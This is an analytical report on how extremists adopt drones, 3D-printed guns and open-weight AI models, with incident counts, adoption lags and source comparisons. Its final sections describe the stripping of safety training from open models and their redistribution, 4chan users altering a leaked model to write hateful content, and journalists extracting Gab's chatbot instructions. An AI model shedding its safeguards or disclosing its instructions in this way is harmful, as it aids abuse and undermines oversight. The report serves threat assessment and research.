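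A separate count in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) had already reached 245 events by 3 July 2026. It covers seven countries and includes Islamic State's affiliates. The paper calls these events both "incidents" and "strikes", so its definition may be looser than ACLED's. By either count, the scale is small compared with Mosul, where Islamic State at its peak carried out as many attacks in two to four months as JNIM and the separatists did in three years.

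Islamic State's African branches have been less active. Its West Africa Province, which fights around Lake Chad, carried out its first documented armed drone strike on 24 December 2024. ACLED analyst Serwat counted ten attacks and six surveillance flights by the group up to the beginning of 2026. ACLED's count of attacks rose to 15 by November.

In late 2024, Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin, and specialists from the basin later went to the Sahel. In January 2026, the Sahel branch used drones in an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital, though sources disagree about whether the drones struck anything or were only used for surveillance. Serwat noted that attackers in an Islamic State video of the raid spoke Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, which fits the idea that experienced operators had come to help.

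A group can also stop improving. Lyammouri and Milnes found that by July 2026 JNIM had demonstrated no new capability in over a year, although it still carried out the most drone attacks. Analysts told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that during 2026 JNIM increased its use of one-way drones, which crash into their targets, but it had first used such drones in 2025. Lyammouri and Milnes think all these groups lack aircraft more than skill. Without a factory or a state sponsor, they can't replace many lost drones.

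### What the war in Ukraine changed

During the war, Ukrainians have reportedly trained or equipped armed groups abroad. A spokesman for the Malian separatists told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had trained the movement's members in a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. Mali's army relies on Russian fighters, so the separatists and Ukraine had a common enemy. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel, and the reporters could not establish who had given the course. Press reports in late 2024 also claimed that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators.

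Even with trainers, the Malian separatists needed about ten months to carry out their first attack, in July 2024. After that they advanced faster than JNIM. In March 2026 they sent about 25 drones, flown by 18 pilots, against an army camp at Gao. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the operation took roughly 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a support team of 54. They adjusted Ukrainian training data for conditions in the Sahel, so these figures are informed guesses. Satellite images from the next day showed no major damage.

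Training by Ukrainians does not explain how JNIM began using drones, since its first drone attack came ten months before the separatists' first. Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not determine whether any of the separatists' training later reached JNIM. JNIM may not have needed it, because videos from the front had made the tactics familiar to anyone with a phone. The region's pilots have become more skilled. In the Lyammouri and Milnes data, the share of operators with only basic skill fell from about 71 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025.

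Mass production also made a different kind of drone easy to get. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) gives a retail price of just under $5,000 for one popular line of the camera quadcopters that both armies use. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video from the aircraft, cost a few hundred dollars. Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. This resembles the second stage of the adoption curve, in which other people pay for the improvements, except that armies paid for much of this. The price gap between the two types doesn't show that prices fell over time, though, and nobody appears to have tracked what armed groups paid.

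Instructional material for lone attackers has increased too. *From Propaganda to Practice* (Peterson, 2026) examines two series of drone manuals by Islamic State supporters, one of which began in December 2025. In October 2024, members of an Islamic State forum repeatedly urged one another to learn from Ukraine and the Sahel. They thought supporters in the West should take the lead, mostly because those supporters had more money. But in April 2026, supporters discussing how best to acquire the knowledge agreed that the simplest way was to travel to Islamic State's territory in Africa. They apparently did not think that reading the manuals was enough, even though they had free access to them.

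### Plots in the West

Peterson describes nine cases of Islamic State supporters in Europe and the United States who had drones or planned to use them:

| Year | Place | What the case involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Hawaii | Surveillance drone; suspect with a military background |
| 2017 | Michigan | Several drones and kits, and explosive material |
| 2019 | Michigan | Surveillance drone for an attack on a military target; suspect with a military background |
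| 2020 | Germany | Drones to support an attack on a military target |
| 2020 | Barcelona | Plot against a football match |
| 2023 | Birmingham | Home-built aircraft with 3D-printed parts |
| 2024 | Phoenix | Plan for a "bomb drone" at a Pride event |
| 2025 | Paris | Plot against a football match |
| 2025 | Belgium | Plan to kill the prime minister with an armed drone |

None of the nine ended in a drone attack, and Peterson does not describe a finished weapon in any of them. The man in Birmingham seems to have got furthest. He built an aircraft that he intended to carry an explosive or a chemical weapon, but the aircraft alone was not a complete weapon. The list covers only supporters of Islamic State, so it leaves out any far-right or nihilistic plots.

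The Phoenix case shows how little substance a drone plot may have. The suspect, then 17, planned to bomb a building and use a drone against the crowd as it fled. Peterson could not tell what type of drone the suspect meant. ABC15's *Man pleads guilty to terroristic threats toward Phoenix Pride celebration in 2024* reports that he had discussed terrorist organisations online and had bomb-making supplies shipped to him, but it does not mention a drone. The FBI arrested him on 18 October 2024, just before the event.

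A grand jury indicted him for terrorism and conspiracy to commit terrorism, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona grand jury indicts juvenile for planning attack at Phoenix Pride Festival*. He eventually pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of making a terroristic threat and attempting to make one. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Prison time for Phoenix Pride threat suspect* reports a sentence of nearly two years, with credit for time served, plus fines and probation. Peterson dates the sentencing to 1 May 2026, but ABC15 dates the plea to April 2025, with sentencing due on 1 May, so one of the two may have the year wrong.

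Peterson sees a growing threat in these cases because the early suspects included serving or former soldiers, while the later ones had less training. This change is certainly evidence of wider interest, but it is weaker evidence of capability, since untrained people are the most likely to fail. Peterson also concludes that the manuals leave a gap between intent and capability, because they cover preparation and construction but not how to conduct an operation.

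Several things probably explain why so few plotters got close. A shop-bought drone can already fly, but a plotter still has to make an explosive, which is dangerous and tends to attract attention. He also needs practice. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that JNIM spent about three months preparing its first attack, in which neither bomb exploded, and JNIM had experienced bomb-makers and a desert to work in, both of which a teenager in a suburb lacks. He can also use a knife instead, which needs no preparation. The police deserve some of the credit too, but it is impossible to say how much, because nobody can know whether a plot that ended in an arrest would have worked.

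Outside the conflict zones, the closest case to sustained drone use by a small cell is in Russia's North Caucasus, where a jihadist group announced in September 2025 that it had obtained four armed quadcopters. The evidence is the group's own magazine.

### How long adoption took

These dates give several measures of adoption lag, some starting from a product's release and others from an earlier group's success. An earlier group's success is often the more useful starting point because it gives later groups a method to copy.

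| Starting point | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer quadcopters, 2010–2013 | Islamic State's filming and reconnaissance, 2014 | 1 to 4 years |
| Consumer quadcopters, 2010–2013 | Islamic State's first killing, October 2016 | 3 to 6 years |
| Islamic State's first killing, October 2016 | JNIM's first attack, September 2023 | Almost 7 years |
| Armed first-person-view drones spread in Ukraine, 2023 | JNIM's first use of the type, February 2025 | 1 to 2 years |
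| JNIM's first attack, September 2023 | Malian separatists' first attack, July 2024 | 10 months |
| JNIM's first attack, September 2023 | Islamic State West Africa Province's first armed strike, December 2024 | 15 months |

Lyammouri and Milnes report that in the Sahel the delay between one group adopting a capability and the next group adopting it has fallen to as little as two months. But groups start preparing well before outsiders can see it. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that JNIM took about fourteen months to prepare its first coordinated drone-and-ground assault across a border, in June 2025, so a two-month gap between two groups' attacks may mean only that both had been training at the same time.

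Routine use depended heavily on organisation. Islamic State went from its first drone killing to at least 60 attacks a month in roughly half a year, because it had spent the previous year or more preparing. JNIM took 21 months to go from its failed debut to sustained operations across several borders. Peterson's cases include no completed attack by a lone supporter in the West, more than thirteen years after quadcopters became easy to buy. Cheaper aircraft are unlikely to make much difference, because the aircraft was already the easiest part to obtain.

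## 3D-printed firearms

A desktop 3D printer uses a computer file to build gun parts from thin layers of melted plastic. Hobbyists design the files, mostly for other hobbyists, and anyone can copy them without limit. A tiny minority of those who download them want to hurt somebody. Open-weight models spread in much the same way, so printed guns are a closer precedent for them than drones, which a factory has to make one at a time. The main difference is that a downloaded model works as soon as someone runs it, while a printed gun still needs metal parts, ammunition and testing. Many of the extremists who tried to make one never completed those steps.

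### From the first design to Halle

In May 2013 a group founded by a Texas law student published the files for a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. Within a week two British journalists had printed the parts on a £1,700 machine and carried them onto a cross-Channel train. Commentators soon warned that the pistol could be used in hijackings and assassinations, but a decade later it had been used in neither. Police forces that test-fired it judged it potentially lethal (Dass, 2024, *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*), but it fired only one shot at a time and wore out quickly. Everytown, an American gun-control group, believes it was more a theoretical threat than a practical one.

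Extremists showed little interest in printed guns at first. Only two right-wing cases are on record for 2017 to 2019, and one was the attack in Halle, in eastern Germany. On Yom Kippur, 9 October 2019, a man tried to force his way into the town's synagogue and massacre the worshippers while livestreaming. He could not get past a locked door. He shot a passer-by dead, then drove to a Turkish restaurant and killed a second person there. Five of his six guns were homemade, and several had printed parts.

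Dass calls Halle the first terrorist attack with guns that had printed components, but printing contributed very little to it. Basra (2022) points out in *The Future is Now* that the only printed part on the attacker's main gun was small and cosmetic. The attacker also owned a factory-made gun, but his manifesto listed proving that improvised weapons work as one of his aims, so he had knowingly given up some reliability to demonstrate them. In the attack, his weapons malfunctioned repeatedly and his explosives were ineffective.

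Researchers disagree about how the far right saw the Halle attack. Dass describes it as a success story for later plotters, while Basra writes that both the far right and the attacker himself regarded it as a failure. Both researchers note that police later found the attacker's manifesto on other suspects' computers. This shows the suspects were interested in him, but as Basra says, they may have read the manifesto as a lesson in what not to do.

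### What changed after 2020

Printers had become much cheaper. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) attributes the rapid progress of consumer printing to the expiry of many patents and a growing worldwide community of designers and hobbyists. By 2025, a printer that could make the parts for a working gun cost $200 to $300, according to *Interest in 3D-Printed Firearms Rising Among Islamist Militants* (Dass, 2025). But printers had been getting cheaper for years, so price alone doesn't explain why cases rose when they did.

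The designs had also improved. Most early all-plastic guns were fragile, and more reliable printed guns often needed factory-made parts that many countries control. In March 2020 a hobbyist in Germany published a design for a semi-automatic gun intended for people under strict gun laws. It needed no parts that European law regulated, and it came with a detailed manual. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It* (Pauwels and Herbach, 2024) attributes the recent advances in printed guns to this release and to the growth of online networks in which hobbyists share designs, knowledge and support.

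Right-wing extremists preferred the 2020 design. It appears in at least 15 of the 23 right-wing cases up to mid-2024 in which someone tried to make or obtain a printed gun, while more powerful and complicated designs appear in none. Both lists of traits described earlier would predict this preference, since the gun was obtainable and comparatively simple.

The hobbyist networks could also pass on the tacit knowledge that extremist communities struggle to teach. Designers released drafts, volunteers built and fired them, and experienced members helped newcomers who got stuck.

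A Swedish case shows how an extremist could benefit. A former member of a neo-Nazi organisation bought a printer in January 2021 and joined the leading hobbyist forum, where he asked about guns and explosives and took part in rooms reserved for testing unreleased designs. He used three usernames, and visited 129 times in about five months under the last one. Basra found that none of his posts revealed his politics or intentions, so the moderators apparently did not know who he was. Police arrested him that November and found gun parts from several designs throughout his house. A court convicted him of weapons and explosives offences but acquitted him of the most serious charge. Prosecutors had not charged him with terrorism because he had no fixed plan or target.

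Even with ten months and expert help, he doesn't seem to have made a reliable weapon. Basra concludes from the early cases that printing is not a quick way to get a gun, because every stage takes time and gives less committed people a reason to stop.

The pandemic complicates all these explanations. Dass suggests that lockdowns pushed people into online spaces where they discovered printed guns. The 2020 design came out the same month much of Europe locked down, so the yearly figures cannot separate the effect of a better design from the effect of the lockdowns.

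### The hobbyists' politics

Most people who print guns do it as a hobby, which is legal in much of the United States. Many hold libertarian views and see gun ownership as a right that no government may take away. *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025), published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, reports that the hobbyist communities discourage extremist ideology and regularly ban it. Several prominent members have condemned right-wing extremists' use of the guns.

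The boundary is less clear for the German who designed the 2020 gun. He told a documentary maker that his network disliked racists and would expel anyone who revealed himself as one, though it could not identify those who kept quiet. Basra later studied the designer's messages and found that he held racist and antisemitic beliefs, had threatened violence and had endorsed right-wing terrorism several times. He died in 2021, and many in the community treat him as a martyr. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, also describes some hobbyists whose posts say they want armed accelerationist action.

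Even so, extremists benefited mainly from people who did not share their aims. In the adoption curve, companies improve the technology, but here unpaid volunteers did most of that work. A company can withdraw a product or add a safeguard, but nobody could do that once thousands of hobbyists had copies of the files.

### What the datasets count

Published totals for 3D-printed guns range from 35 to 342, mostly because they count different things. Two annual surveys from a 3D-printing trade news site, *3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022* (2023) and *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* (2024), cover arrests of anyone, extremist or not, and most of those arrested were ordinary criminals. Pauwels and Herbach count every case in which European right-wing extremists acquired, tried to acquire, possessed or used a firearm, printed or not. *Mitigating the proliferation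 of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives a total for extremists of all kinds.

| What is counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing incidents worldwide, including possession of files | January 2017 – June 2024 | 35 |
| Far-right cases worldwide, from CSOH | To August 2025 | 36 |
| Extremist incidents of any ideology, from UNIDIR | January 2017 – August 2025 | 52 |
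| European right-wing cases with any firearm, from Pauwels and Herbach | January 2019 – April 2024 | 118, of which 17 involved printing |
| Arrests, raids and discoveries of any kind, from Dass | 2013 – March 2024 | 165 |
| The same database, in a later article by Dass | 2013 – August 2025 | 325 |
| Arrests of anyone, from *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* | 2013 – mid-2024 | 342 |

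These sources overlap heavily. Dass also wrote the CSOH article, so its far-right total is not an independent check on his database. All the sources rely largely on press reports, which are more plentiful in some countries than others. Britain had nine of the 35 right-wing incidents, partly because its prosecutors readily use terrorism law against people who only possess the instructions. Three of the nine involved no attempt to make a gun.

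In the count of 35, right-wing incidents rose from four in 2020 to eight in 2021, eight in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with two in the first five months of 2024. Arrests of all kinds also rose and may then have levelled off. The trade site counted one arrest worldwide in 2013, 66 in 2022, 142 in 2023 and 64 in the first half of 2024. These totals depend heavily on a few large police operations. Of the 64 arrests in the first half of 2024, for instance, 14 came from one French investigation and 13 from one in Quebec, together over two-fifths of the total.

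Dass's database nearly doubled between March 2024 and August 2025. He describes it as a work in progress, so some of the growth may be older cases that he found late. Terrorism-linked cases made up 15 per cent of the first 165, and the far right was the largest group among them. Far-right cases rose from 20 to 36 but stayed at 11 or 12 per cent of all cases, so the far right's use of printed guns seems to have grown at about the same rate as everyone else's.

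The most recent of these totals end in August 2025, but later arrests show that the plots have continued. In late August 2026, French authorities charged and jailed a 35-year-old police officer who held violent far-right views, on suspicion of preparing a terrorist act and making weapons, according to Blick's *Un policier arrêté à Paris avec des armes imprimées en 3D* (2026). In November, German police detained an 18-year-old student suspected of planning to attack a mosque within weeks. Investigators initially assessed that several of his printed weapons worked, according to Anadolu's *Germany detains far-right extremist suspected of planning mosque attack* (2026).

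### Finished guns and attacks

Most right-wing extremists who want a gun get one without 3D printing it. Of the 118 European cases, 41 involved at least one legally acquired weapon, often bought on a sport-shooting licence or sold as a harmless imitation. Another 15 involved homemade guns made without printing. Printing was involved in 17 cases, and in ten of those the suspect produced a gun or some components. Pauwels and Herbach do not count complete guns separately from components, so the number of complete guns could be well below ten.

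Of the 35 incidents counted worldwide, 12 involved only the possession of files. Police or press reports tied 19 to a violent plot, and in 13 of these plots a printed gun was the only firearm the suspects had in mind. Eleven of the 19 also involved explosives. In 2022, Basra had likewise found explosives in five of his nine early cases, and he concluded that printed guns were adding to older threats without replacing them.

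Dass's figures on manufacture are harder to interpret. In 2024 he reported that 82 per cent of far-right cases, about 16 of 20, involved making a gun. In the CSOH article, manufacture and attempted manufacture together made up 41 per cent of 36 cases, or about 15. A cumulative count of cases can't fall, so the definition must have changed between the two. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many finished guns extremists have made.

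Some extremists have made 3D-printed guns. A neo-Nazi cell in Finland built several guns of the 2020 design, filmed its members firing them and planned attacks on minorities, infrastructure and political opponents before police intervened in 2023. In June 2025, police in Portugal found that a far-right cell, which included members of the security services, had a printed rifle and a printed pistol.

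Very few of these weapons were fired at anyone. In Dass's 2024 analysis, the perpetrator fired the gun in one of the 20 far-right cases, and police stopped the other 19 first. He credits effective policing, which is probably fair, but his method also favours that result. A case enters his database when somebody reports an arrest, a raid or a discovery, so someone who built a gun, abandoned the plan and hid the weapon would not appear unless it was found. In *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns*, Dass (2025) found 80 cases worldwide involving people under 25, 17 of them far-right. Somebody fired a gun in eight of the 80, and most of those shootings were accidental or unplanned.

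Halle is therefore the only extremist attack in these sources that clearly involved printed gun parts. An American air force sergeant linked to an anti-government movement may also have used a printed part in 2020, when he killed two people in ambushes on security and police officers. He had been a customer of a man who sold printed devices that make a rifle fire automatically, but no public document establishes whether he used one.

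The far-right counts also leave out the December 2024 killing of an American healthcare chief executive, allegedly with a printed gun. In its coverage of that case, The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that seizures of printed guns in New York State rose from 100 in 2019 to 637 in 2022.

Some extremists have considered printing guns or gun parts but gave up or failed. The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022 wrote twice in his diary about printing a component, but he could buy guns legally and did not bother. A Singaporean teenager who planned to attack mosques discussed the idea with a gun maker in the United States, then dropped it because of the cost and technical problems. A British propagandist whose videos the Buffalo killer admired tried to print a gun but produced nothing that resembled one.

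### Four motives

Court filings and press reports on the 35 right-wing cases suggest that people wanted printed guns for four reasons, and some had more than one reason.

The most common reason for printing a gun, found in 17 cases, was to get around gun laws or a lack of other guns. An American with a burglary conviction could not legally own a firearm, so he printed them. An English 17-year-old who wanted to kill a friend asked an undercover officer for either a printed gun or a sawn-off shotgun. Dass estimates that an illegal gun in Europe costs about £5,000, while a printed one costs a few hundred pounds at most. People who print a gun also avoid dealing with a criminal who might be an informer.

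Some wanted the gun as a symbol. The Halle attacker hoped to prove a point to other extremists. Members of the Finnish cell posed with their guns in front of a swastika flag, and the American with the burglary conviction had painted swastikas on the printer.

In six of the 23 cases in which someone tried to make or obtain a printed gun, the suspect already had conventional ones. One was an American soldier who could legally have bought more. These six cases are also used as evidence of a symbolic motive, on the reasoning that someone who already has a rifle doesn't need a printed one. But a gun owner might also want a spare, so owning other guns doesn't establish the motive.

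Money was an important motive in five cases. A man in West Virginia sold more than 600 printed conversion devices and advertised them to members of an anti-government movement. A Frenchman arrested in Belgium in January 2024 ran a network that sold printed guns, but he also believed in arming the population against an oppressive state, so his financial and ideological motives are hard to separate.

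### Why jihadists lagged behind

Basra found no jihadist in Europe who had tried to make or acquire a printed gun by mid-2022, and he called the reason a mystery. Among several explanations offered since, Dass argues that jihadist groups are concentrated in the Middle East and North Africa, where ordinary guns are easy to buy, while the far right is concentrated in Europe, where they are not. This fits armed groups well, including the rebels in Myanmar who were short of conventional weapons and used the 2020 design in combat. But it cannot explain the lack of known attempts by Islamic State's supporters in Europe, who live under the same gun laws as the neo-Nazis.

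Those supporters may have had less need to print guns. Earlier research cited by Pauwels and Herbach found that jihadists in Europe usually got firearms through criminal contacts. Jihadist propaganda also recommended knives, vehicles and explosives, which had already killed many people. Dass adds that no jihadist had carried out a successful attack with a printed gun for others to copy. This explanation is less convincing, because the far right took up printed guns with only the Halle attack to copy.

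Elkind suggests in *3D-Printed Warfare* (2026) that the lack of a religious ruling on printed weapons may be another obstacle for jihadists. This obstacle seems minor, since jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral. A better explanation is that they have had less exposure to gun files than the far right. Far-right forums share libraries of weapons manuals and encourage members to stockpile arms for a race war, so members are likely to come across gun files without looking for them. Jihadist forums rarely shared such files before 2024.

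Jihadist supporters have begun to show interest in printed guns. In August 2024 an Islamic State supporter posted manuals for them on one of the group's main messaging platforms, and other users responded favourably. Two months later an unofficial media outlet circulated a poster recommending the 2020 design for lone attackers. Dass thought in March 2025 that this was still only talk. In September 2025 American prosecutors charged a former National Guard member with trying to send al-Qaeda more than 100 printed conversion devices and some handgun parts, but the supposed al-Qaeda contact was an undercover agent.

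Jihadists have made more practical use of 3D printers for drones. The Birmingham student who built a drone for Islamic State used a printer, and Belgian police found one when they broke up a suspected drone plot in Antwerp in October 2025. The United Nations has reported that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, is experimenting with printed weapons and drone parts. Elkind expects printed weapons to continue to supplement simpler methods.

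### How long adoption took

| Starting point | Later use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First public design, May 2013 | First recorded right-wing case, 2017 | About 4 years |
| First public design, May 2013 | Halle attack, October 2019 | 6 years 5 months |
| Improved design, March 2020 | German extremist offers one for sale to an undercover officer, 2020 | Less than 10 months |
| Improved design, March 2020 | London man charged over printed-gun manuals, in a jihadist case, January 2023 | 2 years 10 months |
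| Improved design, March 2020 | Islamic State supporters promote the design, October 2024 | 4 years 7 months |

The far right took years to do anything with the first printed gun but only months to try the improved one. Much of the earlier delay evidently came from waiting for a design file worth using. For open-weight models, the equivalent starting point for measuring this delay is the release of a model good enough for a particular task, which may come long after the first open model.

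Extremists tried the improved gun soon after its release, but neither Dass nor CSOH describes an extremist attack with it by August 2025, more than five years after the release. Several cells had built the gun by then, and at least one had practised with it.

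## Open-weight models without safety training

Hobbyists do most of the work on safety-stripped AI models, as they do on printed guns. A safety-stripped model is an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. People with modest technical skills can make this change, and many publish the result for anyone to download. An extremist can therefore use a model that someone else altered for their own reasons, instead of making one.

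### From original to application

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) traced this supply from the people who remove models' safeguards to the programs built on those models. It searched the largest model-sharing platform for uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 that appeared to have had their safeguards removed. An AI classifier rejected about 30 per cent of the 17,727 results as false hits and sorted the rest. Of these, 3,471 were originals, whose publishers had deliberately weakened or removed the safety training, and 8,164 were compressed copies of models that had already been altered this way. The other 725 were blends of several models or collections of training data.

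That is an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are spread unevenly. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's averaged about two. The copies matter because the originals are often too large for a home computer or in a format that only a programmer would know how to run.

The people who strip safety training from models are mostly different from those who copy the stripped models. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61 per cent of them did so only once. At least 1,011 accounts published copies, but only 24 per cent of the accounts that published originals also published copies. Copying is also far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 per cent of all the copies, and the largest made 36 per cent. The largest account takes public requests, so its output partly reflects what users ask for. Another of the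 three converts thousands of ordinary models, and stripped models are a small part of its work.

Deleting an original model does little to remove the copies in other people's accounts. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three big redistributors disappeared from the platform, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs believes those models still exist elsewhere, which is likely, but it did not count them.

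Production sped up in November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of safety training. Producers had been publishing about 89 originals a month, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. They strip whatever good models are available. Models from Chinese developers rose from 1 per cent of new entries in early 2024 to 55 per cent by the spring of 2025, and have stayed near half since then. 10a Labs attributes this to the popularity of one Chinese model family, not to a preference for Chinese models.

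10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on stripped models on the main site for sharing code. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16 per cent each. Most of the others were for sexual role-play, storytelling or writing code. The classifier labelled 411 applications, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It labelled the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Nobody checked these labels against a human's judgements, so the figure of a quarter is approximate. None of the categories 10a Labs describes is specific to extremism.

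### Why applications followed ease of installation

In mid-2024 developers published about 30 of these applications a month. By late 2025 they were publishing between 140 and 188. The number began to rise quickly in mid-2025, as a service that lets people install a model in one step improved. A wider choice of stripped models doesn't fit the timing, because production of those models jumped several months later. The user instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention the service, while 14 per cent mention downloading a model directly from the main platform.

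A single family of models stripped of safety training powers 499 applications, or 30 per cent, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the one-step service offering it by default. Models from the producer whose originals led to 1,800 copies power only 109. Developers who want a chatbot that won't refuse requests have little reason to compare thousands of nearly identical models, so they take the one that is easy to install.

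This evidence is suggestive, but 10a Labs has no comparison group. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, making small programs of every kind easier to write. If applications built on ordinary models grew just as quickly, easier installation of models stripped of safety training would explain less of the rise. The finding is consistent with the history of 3D-printed guns, where uptake also grew only after an easier design appeared.

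### Why the totals differ

Other counts of safety-stripped models range from over 6,000 to 11,598. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the same platform by keyword and found 8,608 entries from 1,303 accounts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with about 1,200 known examples and used the links between models and training data to find 11,598. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The most recent count, by Stokel-Walker (2026) in the newsletter *Transformer*, is more than 6,500.

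| What is counted | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only, from 10a Labs | To early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| Originals, copies, blends and training data, from 10a Labs | To early March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Entries matching a list of keywords, from Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Models without effective safeguards, from Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| Models labelled as stripped by one particular method, from Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |
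| Models with any of three common labels, from Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |

Much of the difference comes from counting copies. Sokhansanj counted copies as well as originals, so his 8,608 is more comparable to the 12,360 than to the 3,471. His keywords also included "roleplay", which matches some models made for fiction. The two most recent totals depend on labels that publishers choose, so they miss models with a different label or none.

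Lin and colleagues used a broader definition that included any model without safeguards, even if it never had safety training. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary research model that its developer released without safeguards. Most of the people who downloaded it probably wanted a starting point for their own work.

None of these totals is a count of users. Sokhansanj added up 43.1 million downloads, but one person can download the same model many times, for instance each time they rent a new computer. For comparison, a single popular model of modest size, with its safety training intact, had 38.4 million downloads. The 8,608 entries were about 0.4 per cent of everything on the platform.

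His data also raise doubts about 10a Labs' emphasis on compressed copies. Nearly half of Sokhansanj's entries were compressed, but they accounted for only about 10 per cent of the downloads. Although the labels he relied on are patchy and some people download full-size models to compress them, the number of copies is a poor guide to how much people use them.

### Mostly other people's purposes

Most of the people who make and use these models are not extremists. Lin and colleagues searched for applications built on these models and found 52 on the web and 229 on a code-sharing site. The applications mainly offered unrestricted chat and erotic role-play, with some hacking assistance and malicious code. The researchers also found 32 listings for such models in three underground forums, with much the same purposes. Some of this is serious crime, including sexual material about children, but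 it is not political violence.

Other uses are legitimate. According to Michigan Public, security researchers use models stripped of safety training, and police may use them to simulate attacks. The developer of one stripping tool objects on principle to a handful of companies deciding what an AI may discuss. Hobbyists who design 3D-printed guns have similar politics. The people who strip models also work quickly. Sokhansanj found that the number of stripped models tended to surge after major open-weight releases.

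### What fringe communities have built

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a YouTube channel who was not himself an extremist, made the first widely known model that wrote like an extremist. He further trained an existing open-weight model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum where racism and conspiracy theories are common. Fortune (2022) reported that the training data contained 134.5 million posts written over three and a half years.

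Kilcher then let the model post on the board. Over about three days, his bots wrote more than 30,000 messages. According to The Next Web, some users soon suspected a bot and others blamed government agents, but most did not notice that nine more bots were posting alongside the first. People downloaded the model over 1,000 times before the hosting platform removed it. The bots' posts were not a case of adoption by the board's users, who were the subjects of Kilcher's experiment. They did take an interest later. Koblentz-Stenzler (2024), in *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, monitored far-right forums between April and July 2023 and found users recommending the model to one another, though the recommendations alone do not show that anyone used it.

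4chan's users began their own experiments in 2023. On 24 February Meta released a language model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a copy on 4chan. *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) found that users had altered the model within two weeks of the leak and were circulating guides for others. They made it produce antisemitic claims, play racist and political caricatures, and write stories of extreme violence. Some built similar characters on a commercial chatbot service instead.

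Two weeks is far shorter than any of the lags for drones or printed guns, but the task was also far easier. Siegel describes users bypassing the model's safety features, but the leaked model had little or no safety training to bypass. The users wanted offensive text, which even a model that writes badly can produce. This was trial use, and its scale is unclear because Siegel worked largely from screenshots that users had posted. People outside the far right also used the leak. VICE's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* describes a bot that a researcher built from the same files. By June 2023, Siegel noted, people on other sites were collaborating on more sophisticated models without safeguards, which anyone on 4chan could download.

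Koblentz-Stenzler also found posts about violence. One user suggested that an AI without restrictions could teach people about targets and homemade bombs, and others claimed that language models could help program drones for attacks. She writes that such ideas were already "being discussed and acted upon", but her examples are posts about what a model could do, and none describes an attempt.

### Gab's chatbots

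Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has gone furthest in turning an ideological AI into a product. In January 2023, its founder, Andrew Torba, called on fellow Christians to enter an AI arms race. Thalen's *‘Based AI’* reported soon afterwards that the company had started to build its own tools. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that Gab launched its chatbots on 23 January 2024 with 81 characters, including Galileo, Charles Darwin and Adolf Hitler.

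WIRED tested the chatbots a few weeks later, when there were 91, and found that the Hitler character denied the Holocaust, as did a character with no obvious connection to the subject. WIRED also got the default chatbot to reveal its instructions, which listed beliefs for it to hold, such as that the 2020 American election was rigged and that climate change is a scam.

Those instructions suggest that Gab did not need a specially trained model, since a company can get much of the same effect by giving an existing model a written description of a character. Some of Gab's left-wing characters denounced the company and its founder, as one would expect from a general model playing many parts. Nobody outside Gab seems to know which model it uses. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* states that the company trained the model on posts from Gab, but also that no public information exists about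 its training.

Usage is almost as unclear. Torba told WIRED that the service was gaining 100,000 users a week, but when asked for evidence he cited only his position as chief executive. Better figures exist for X, where on 12 July 2025 Gab's chatbot began answering anyone who tagged it. Within a few weeks, people had tagged it in over 92,000 posts and it had replied more than 56,000 times. About a quarter of its posts touched on antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel. Over roughly five months, people tagged Grok, X's own chatbot, in more than 44 million posts. Combat Antisemitism Movement calls Gab's chatbot a fringe tool, and the comparison with Grok supports this.

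Gab uses AI routinely, and chatbots have been part of its service for nearly three years. But Gab, which is friendly to extremists, hosts the models itself, so a user who asked one about explosives would be trusting the company with a record of the question.

A second forum, 8kun, had less success. In early 2024 the site, where the QAnon conspiracy theory grew, was training a chatbot on its users' posts and offering a trial version to paying subscribers. WIRED found the chatbot's published answers practically incoherent. 8kun's owner said training would take about a year.

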